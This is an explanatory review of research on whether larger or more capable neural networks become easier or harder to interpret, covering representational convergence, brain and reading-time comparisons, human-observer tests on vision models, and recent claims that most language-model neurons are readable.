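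Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) say in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies disagree partly because they use different criteria for alignment, and a pair of models can meet some criteria but not others. The trend held for broad categories, but there is little evidence of it for the overall geometry of the vectors or for fine distinctions between images and text.

Training doesn't always make models more similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their average CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are, was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. Much of their similarity therefore comes from their shared architecture. The paper suggests that models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently, much as mammals have similar early visual systems but different systems for planning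 and movement. If so, convergence would be least helpful for reading a model's reasoning, which is where researchers would most want to look for a hidden plan.

### Comparing models with brains and readers

Models may agree because they learn from the same kinds of human-made photographs, text and code, rather than because the world allows only one good description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Similarity scores also don't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that they can't settle what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, if two models always group foxes seen at dusk with dogs, a high score doesn't show whether they share the concept "dog" or "dog or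 fox at dusk".

A more direct approach is to compare models with people and other primates. Huh and colleagues say that models are becoming more aligned with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) infers from their hypothesis that larger models should match brain recordings better if brains and models both approximate the same reality.

For image models, this was true only up to a point. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. For each network, they fitted a linear map from a layer's activations to the neurons' responses, then tested its predictions on images left out of the fitting. The networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the responses worse. Each monkey saw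 only 14 images, shown at many positions, but the same decline appeared in three other sets of recordings.

A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), reports that networks became better at predicting the neurons' responses until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that, predictions worsened as accuracy increased. This looks like Olah's curve, but the vertical axis measures similarity to a monkey's neurons rather than how well people can read the network.

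Greater accuracy does not seem to make the decline inevitable. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of an image other than those people had marked as important. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the standard networks did. This suggests that the decline comes mainly from the training data and objective rather than from capability itself.

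Language models show a similar reversal. Psychologists predict how long people take to read a word from its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, which is higher for less predictable words. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, calculated surprisal using 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They compared it with the reading times of 181 people who read stories and the eye movements of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted the human data best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

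The larger models made these errors partly because they had learned so much. For instance, they could predict names more easily than human readers could, so they underestimated how long people would spend on them. Earlier studies had found that better language models fitted reading times better, but those studies mostly used weaker models. Oh and Schuler (2023) report in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that most models of contemporary size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny amount by current standards, and then diverge from human expectations.

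Surprisal is computed from a model's output, so it is weak evidence about the internals. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, tested how well models' internal vectors predict reading times and brain scans. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a regression more predictors, so they compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same size. On most datasets, the trained model's advantage shrank as size increased, reaching zero at around a few billion parameters.

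Other comparisons also support convergence. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which the distances between language models' vectors for colour words resembled the distances people perceive between the colours, and the resemblance was closer in larger models. Linsley and colleagues cite studies in which the decisions of more accurate image models, including their mistakes, were more like people's. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that the early layers of DINOv3, a vision model, best predicted activity in early visual areas of the human brain, while its later layers best predicted activity in higher areas such as the prefrontal cortex. It also found that larger versions of DINOv3 resembled the brain more than smaller ones did.

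*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) covers a wider range of models. It compares 630 networks, including language models of up to 72 billion parameters, with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and presents the results as evidence of convergence across scales. It measures similarity using CKA, which Gröger and colleagues found rises with width alone, so any trend with model size would need correcting for width before it could count as evidence against the declines.

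These results don't show a single trend. A model can sort colours as people do and still predict names far better than people can. The declines in similarity to monkey neurons and human reading times are well documented, but reading times reflect how quickly people process words, which may have little to do with the concepts they use to think.

### Why likeness is different from readability

A model could work exactly like a human brain and still be unreadable, since neuroscientists can't read most of what happens in a brain either. The brain comparisons fit a weighted sum of many activations to a brain recording, and that sum can predict the recording well even if nobody can interpret any of the individual activations.

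A model can also work differently from people and still be easy to understand. Linsley and colleagues describe the strategies of highly accurate image models as often inscrutable, but their examples include relying on watermarks and backgrounds. People don't recognise objects that way, but they can easily understand that a network has learned to look for a watermark. The larger language models in Oh and Schuler's 2022 study differed from human readers partly because they were better at predicting names, which is also easy to explain.

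A model can still be easier to read if it represents things as people do, because people already have words for those things and can check the labels against their own judgement. Linsley and colleagues report that the networks they trained to attend to the same image regions as people yielded interpretable hypotheses about which features drive the monkeys' neurons. But a familiar label can also mislead people if it fits most of what a feature responds to and they stop looking for the rest. Comparing a model with a brain can't reveal this error, so researchers also have to test whether people can predict what a feature will respond to.

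## Tests with human observers on vision models

The most direct way to test whether people can interpret a unit is to show them images it responds to and ask them to predict how it will respond to a new one. Vision models suit this test because participants need no training to look at pictures.

### Choosing the image that excites a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used human participants to test nine image models. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant then saw two new images, one strongly activating and one weakly activating, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. If participants either recognise the pattern or guess, a score of 80% means that they recognised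 it in 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the other 40%.

The smallest model was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others varied in width, depth, architecture and training. Two of them, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), had counterparts with the same architecture trained using CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with captions. These counterparts learned from 400 million captioned images instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.

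The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. Across all versions of the experiment, more than 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

Participants scored about 80% on every model, and they did no better on larger models or on those trained with more data. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to how well people could read their units.

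The researchers also ran a version whose examples were synthetic images that a program had optimised to activate the unit. Scores were lower for all seven models they tested this way, and seemed to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

An average over a whole model can hide differences between its layers. In both CLIP models, later layers were easier to read than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on huge datasets may make later layers more readable and early layers less so.

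### What the null result rules out

Before the main experiment, the researchers decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between two models would matter in practice, and they chose enough units to probably detect a difference that large. In their pilot, the standard deviation of scores across units was about 15 points. With 84 units per model, the difference between two models' average scores then has a standard error of about 2.3 points. They would therefore rarely miss a true difference of 10 points, but they would usually miss a true difference of 3 points.

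So the result is good evidence against a large effect of scale over the range tested, but not against a slow trend. If readability fell by three points with every tenfold increase in parameters, the experiment could easily have missed it, since its largest model was only 13 times the size of its smallest. The same trend would have lowered readability by another seven points in the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't test that model because its developers hadn't released the weights.

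Most of the size comparisons also changed the architecture, so a gain in interpretability from size could have offset a loss from a newer design. The comparisons of training data are less confounded, but the CLIP models also had a different training objective.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed another weakness of the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which is that participants could sometimes find the right answer by elimination. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other image must be the answer, even if the participant doesn't know what the unit detects. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on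 a vision transformer.

In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. Against these new baselines, ResNet-50 was about 23 points above chance and the vision transformer about 27, which reverses their order. However, the gap between the models is small enough to be noise in both comparisons, so neither order is reliable. The control experiment casts more doubt on the absolute scores, because it suggests that people understood fewer units than a score of 80% implies.

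### Replacing people with a measure of image similarity

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the task with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two images are. For each new image q, their method calculates

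Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating examples.

If q⁺ is the correct image and q⁻ the incorrect one, the probability of choosing correctly is σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the difference in Δ affects that probability. If both images fit the examples equally well, the probability is 50%. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of images.

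The score correlated closely with the earlier human data, at 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for individual units. Noise in the human data limited the correlation for individual units to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to choose units that nobody had tested, taking the 42 it rated most readable and the 42 it rated least readable in each of two networks. They then tested 236 people, who did much better on the units with high scores.

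The researchers used this measure to compare more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54 between ImageNet accuracy and average score. This is clearer evidence of a decline than the experiment on nine models could provide, but accuracy accounts for only about 30% of the variation between models. Many of the models are also variants of the same few designs, so they provide less evidence than 835 independent designs would.

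The most readable units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. Most of the difference between models came from their least readable units, and in some models a distinct group of units scored close to chance. A high average score is therefore little help to someone searching a model for a hidden mechanism.

Capability and size can have different effects. The researchers tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 passes through its training data, with its size and architecture unchanged. Its average score jumped in the first pass, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for features such as colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. In contrast, units in the relatively wide layers of a network tended to score higher. This is what one would expect if extra room reduces superposition,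 though wide layers also differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as their depth.

The automated score is higher when the images that most activate a unit look alike, a limitation that matters for advanced models. A unit that responds to birthdays, for instance, might be activated by images of cakes, balloons and cards, which a person could connect more easily than a similarity measure could. The researchers checked the score against people on only nine models, so part of the apparent decline could come from features that are more abstract but still readable.

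### Pointing to features and naming them

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination, and they tested SAE features instead of neurons. They compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models trained on labeled images, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four were about the same size as ViT-B.

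The researchers trained an SAE on the final layer of each model. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs from a wide range of categories, they selected the three features that contributed most to a model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps of where it is active in those photographs.

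In the first task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels where the feature is no more active than at the click, and m, the same share for a pixel with average activation. If p is below m, the click scores 0.5 × p/m. If p is above m, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m). For example, when m is 0.7, a click with p at 0.85 scores 0.75, and one with p at 0.35 scores 0.25. A click at average activation always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

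This puts all features on one scale, but the scale is slightly biased. Someone clicking at random would average 0.5 if m were 0.5, but only 0.4 if m were 0.7. Features that are active in one small area tend to have a high m, so their scores come out slightly too low.

In the second task, participants described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a separate CLIP model to measure how well each description fitted the feature's strongest images. They also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people across the two tasks. The table shows the pointing scores multiplied by 100.

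| Model | Training data | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captioned images | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
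| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on both tasks. Scores for how well individual descriptions fitted ran only from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated features averaged 0.19, so the small differences between models mean more than they seem to. People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at pointing to its features and agreed least about what those features were. A researcher who labels features alone, with nothing to check the labels against, could easily be overconfident in the same way.

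The pointing result depends partly on the method used to decide where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B still ranked first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Participants may also have gained some points by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature. This would raise scores most for supervised models if training on labels makes their features respond to whole objects.

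### Whether capability explains the gap

Colin and colleagues conclude that the gap is not a result of greater capability, because none of their readability scores correlated significantly with performance on three visual tasks. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for image classification, between −0.54 and −0.77 for segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions), and close to zero for grouping the parts of an object. The classification correlations are about as negative as the correlation across 835 models, so the experiment is consistent with a moderate decline in readability as capability grows, or with none.

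Readability correlated with how concentrated a feature's activity was within an image, at 0.91 for pointing and 0.99 for the fit of descriptions. Models that agreed with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, also had more readable features. Agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features, which are useful but hard for people to understand. Their results on concentration suggest a simpler explanation. Many of these models' features are active across large areas and mix an object with its surroundings, so participants can't tell which part of the image matters. DINOv3's training encourages features tied to small areas. It scored more than eight points higher than DINOv2 at pointing and is among the most capable models in the group. If that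 training method is the reason, developers can recover some readability without giving up capability.

The experiment provides little evidence about scale, because five of the six models were about the same size. In the one comparison of sizes, people were better at pointing to the larger supervised model's features and agreed more about what they were, but their descriptions didn't fit the features any better.

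### Comparing the designs

People can pass a recognition test without being able to name what they recognise. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Someone could match a new photograph of a cat to the cats among the neuron's examples, but the label "cats" would be wrong. Testing SAE features instead of neurons should reduce this problem and may also make comparisons between models fairer. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that tests on neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

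SAEs help some layers more than others. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used their automated score to test SAEs on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, and found no clear benefit. On a ResNet-50 layer that scored 0.854, SAE features scored up to 0.922. Superposition may therefore explain some of the low scores of neurons, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, since Colin and colleagues still found large differences between models after using SAEs.

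An SAE also leaves out part of a model's activity. In the 2026 experiment, the SAEs captured about 72% of the variation in the two supervised models' activations, compared with 90% for SigLIP. The SAEs captured the least variation in the three models whose features people could locate best. Colin and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction can't explain their ranking, because a bad SAE should make a model look less readable. But a test of how much of each model's activity people can read might rank the models differently, since nobody knows how readable the missing parts are.

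The choice of measure matters too. Pointing and naming gave similar rankings of the six models. But *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the standard automated measures of a vision SAE's interpretability do not correlate with one another, or with a caption-based score that matched people's judgements in a user study. A trend in one of the standard measures is therefore weak evidence about what people can read.

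### What tests of single units leave out

All these experiments use images that activate a unit strongly, and people understand much less about its behaviour on other images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated their test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, taking the new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. Units that people read well in the easier test were not reliably readable in the harder one. The researchers considered the harder test fair because the distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the most extreme images formed a separate group.

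A random sample can also miss rare units. If 1% of a model's units were unreadable, a sample of 84 would have a 43% chance of containing none of them. Colin and colleagues tested more features, but only those in the last layer that mattered most for classifying ordinary photographs. Their test would probably miss a feature that becomes important only in unusual situations.

None of the participants had to say how units work together, so the tests provide almost no evidence about circuits. Colin and colleagues warn that a model with readable features may still behave unpredictably on data unlike its training data.

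## Reading single neurons in small and large models

People take longer to check a neuron in a language model than in an image model, because they have to read passages of text instead of glancing at photographs. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), so one person spending five minutes on each would need 25,600 hours to label them all. Researchers have therefore given most of the labelling to other language models. In 2023 this method explained very few neurons, and it did worse on larger models. By late 2026, some researchers believed that most neurons in large models are readable and that size makes them easier to read.

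### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They first showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and asked it to explain the neuron. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some new passages, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than guessing.

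Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "Paris", 2 on "France" and 0 on two other words. If the explanation is "names of places", the simulated activations might be 8, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation between the real and simulated activations is about 0.73, even though the explanation misses that the neuron responds mostly to the city.

About 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's neurons (1.7%) had explanations that scored above 0.7, meaning the simulation accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activations. These scores were measured on a mix of random passages and passages chosen because they strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7.

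Scores also fell as the model being explained got larger. Later layers were harder to explain than earlier ones, and larger models have more layers. Bills and colleagues warned that this trend might reflect the limits of their method. Some neurons in later layers seemed to respond to the upcoming word, which GPT-4 could easily miss when looking for a pattern in the words so far. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the explanations, so the low scores were partly due to the limits of the explaining model.

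### The cat-and-car neuron, reconsidered

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, had also co-written *Zoom In*, which made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron the standard example of polysemanticity. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, and has changed his mind about both the project and the paper. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly.

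Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. A bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. He reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

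It is easy to find a label that fits examples you have already seen. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and proposes that they are all made in Italy. To check that label, you would have to see whether the neuron also responds to Italian shoes and ignores Spanish tiles. The V-shape label does well on the examples Cammarata gives, because it covers the pool table, which nobody would have predicted from "cats and cars". But a few chosen examples can't show how often the label is right across all images.

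Cammarata also rejects the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector in one layer seems to spread across dog neurons in the next. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from them. He says none does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This removes a famous example of superposition from InceptionV1, but it doesn't affect the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which do store more features than they have dimensions.

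His most direct evidence about scale comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, which he blames on architectural problems that overloaded the later layers. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with changes other designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific kinds.

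Because these are versions of one design, they are a better test of scale than the nine models of various designs that Zimmermann and colleagues compared. But Cammarata judged the neurons himself, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested other people. The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. The original InceptionV1 had the highest average score in the automated comparison of 835 image models, so the newer architectures did not seem to make units more readable. The results may differ because the automated score is higher when the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike. A neuron for a shape shared by cats, cars and pool tables would score badly, even if its label were correct.

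### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern early in training and then branches out into related ones. He describes one neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

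Superposition would also produce neurons that respond to several things, but it groups features that rarely occur together. Many groupings would work equally well, so researchers can learn little from the one a network ends up with. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's meanings are related, and each new one should develop from an earlier one during training. Researchers could test this by training the same network several times from different random starting points. The groupings should differ between runs if superposition is the cause, but should often be similar if recursive generalization is.

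Some neurons take careful investigation to understand. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into seemingly random letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool used to study it analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

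These examples support the suspicion that the 2023 scores were low partly because the tools were poor. They also make it harder to say when a neuron is polysemantic. If a reader can always look longer for a common theme, failing to find one never counts as evidence that there isn't one. Cammarata makes a similar point, writing that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". So a fair test has to fix the label first and then check it on new inputs.

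### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neuron poles in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. The difference between this 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 doesn't by itself show a large gain in readability because, as thezvi points out, the two figures measure different things.

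According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The model's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the whole increase from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard.

The standard has changed a lot since 2023, when an explanation had to predict a neuron's activation token by token and reach a correlation of 0.7. The new figures depend on a judgement about whether the neuron has one main function, often with "small related offshoots". An explanation could identify that function correctly and still fail the 2023 test by misjudging how strongly the neuron responds to different examples. Researchers could score the new descriptions with the 2023 method to find out how much of the increase comes from better tools.

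How readable a neuron seems also depends on which activations are counted. Cammarata says that including weak ones tends to add related meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. He says that in the relatively small sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures if he counts only strong activations. He regards any single score as a rough guide, and included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it.

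The unit of counting also differs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. GPT-2 XL's activation function never goes far below zero, so its neurons have, in effect, only one pole. In many newer models, including Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron that is strongly positive on legal text and strongly negative on recipes would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron has two jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

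The most informative comparison for capability is therefore between GPT-2 XL, at 70%, and Qwen3-32B, at 90%. Qwen3-32B is about twenty times as large and far more capable, so the comparison suggests that neurons in the stronger model are easier to describe. However, the models also differ in architecture and training data, and the two percentages count different units.

The number of hard cases still goes up. Cammarata estimates that about 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 92,000, don't have one main meaning. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, for a total of 1,638,400 neurons and about 3.3 million poles, two per neuron. If 10% of those poles lack a single main job, that is about 328,000 poles. The 2–4% that nobody yet understands amount to 66,000 to 131,000.

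### Testing whether descriptions predict anything

On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper with more formal tests, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on any one token. They asked whether the model depends on only a few neurons at a time, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

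To answer the first question, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, the average surprisal of the correct next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly justifies judging neurons mainly by their strong activations, as Cammarata does.

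But a small average rise in loss can hide large failures. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, so a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the whole rise came from one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its previous probability. A rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore depend on the deleted activations even if deleting them barely changed the average.

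Tigges and colleagues looked for a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Counting modes differs from checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because texts that look unrelated can lead to the same computation. The researchers consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A reader who checked only a handful of examples would probably miss that second meaning.

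They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A separate model, using only the description, could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted simulated activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was highly active. The descriptions also helped an AI model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

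The last result is impressive because a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones. The detection result is weaker than it sounds. Random text is easy to tell apart from the right kind of passage, so the test doesn't show whether a description of a neuron that fires on nurses would wrongly include doctors. Accuracy of 95% can also produce many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge will find 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the others, so the neuron will have fired in only 16% of the flagged passages.

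Some texts would also strongly activate a random direction in the same space as the neurons, and an AI agent might find a plausible description for those texts too. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines in their analysis of circuits. The case for studying neurons depends on how much easier they are to interpret than random directions, and on whether they have fewer modes, for example.

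### Whether larger models have narrower neurons

Cammarata argues that "bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, provides some independent support. It looked for more than 100 features using probes limited to a few neurons at a time. On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but different features changed with scale in different ways. The study also reports that early layers store many features in superposition, which one would not expect from Cammarata's account.

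A neuron that responds to a narrower range of inputs is easier to label, but a model needs more such neurons to cover the same inputs. If a small model has one neuron for cars and a large one has fifty for different kinds of car, each of the fifty may be clearer, but someone who wants to know everything the large model does with cars has to find them all.

The most relevant measurements come from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short LessWrong post that links to a longer paper. It is the author's first post on the forum and has not been peer-reviewed, so the results need independent confirmation. The post measures how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the same amount as in the Goodfire experiment. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 are dense, meaning they use all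 their neurons on every token.

In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. The number needed rose.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
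| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, or 36,864 in total, and needs 37.9% of them, about 14,000. The largest has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, or 1,333,248 in total, and needs 21.5%, about 286,000. The total grows 36-fold while the share falls by a little less than half, so the number needed grows about twentyfold.

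These results can support either side. The falling share fits with neurons becoming narrower, since each would then contribute on fewer tokens. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs twenty times as many neurons for one token as the smallest. At five minutes per neuron, a person would take about 24,000 hours to read them all, rather than 1,200. The labels could be reused for new tokens, and AI agents could do much of the work. In every family, the number of neurons needed also grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

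Interactions between neurons are a bigger problem than labels, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. There are about 98 million pairs among 14,000 neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000, roughly 400 times as many. Most of these pairs probably don't matter for any given prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and used them to trace circuits, but a reader still has to work out which pairs matter.

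The measurement is a limited guide to readability because it counts the neurons that a model needs, whether or not anyone can describe them. The test may also be slightly harder for better models to pass. For example, a 2.9% rise allows an extra loss of 0.087 for a weak model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for a strong model with a loss of 2.0. This smaller allowance could explain some of the growth in the number of neurons.

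The post also raises doubts about how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts that the model chose for each token, but they kept every neuron in a "shared" expert that is always on. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If neurons are ranked across all layers instead of within each one, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

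In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which experts handle each token, and this can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code will respond only to code, even if it would respond to many other things in other text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from how the tokens were grouped. inneratom-ai's post doesn't include this check for the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

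### What labelled neurons leave unexplained

Few of Cammarata's critics deny that he has found readable neurons, but most question how much this helps. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

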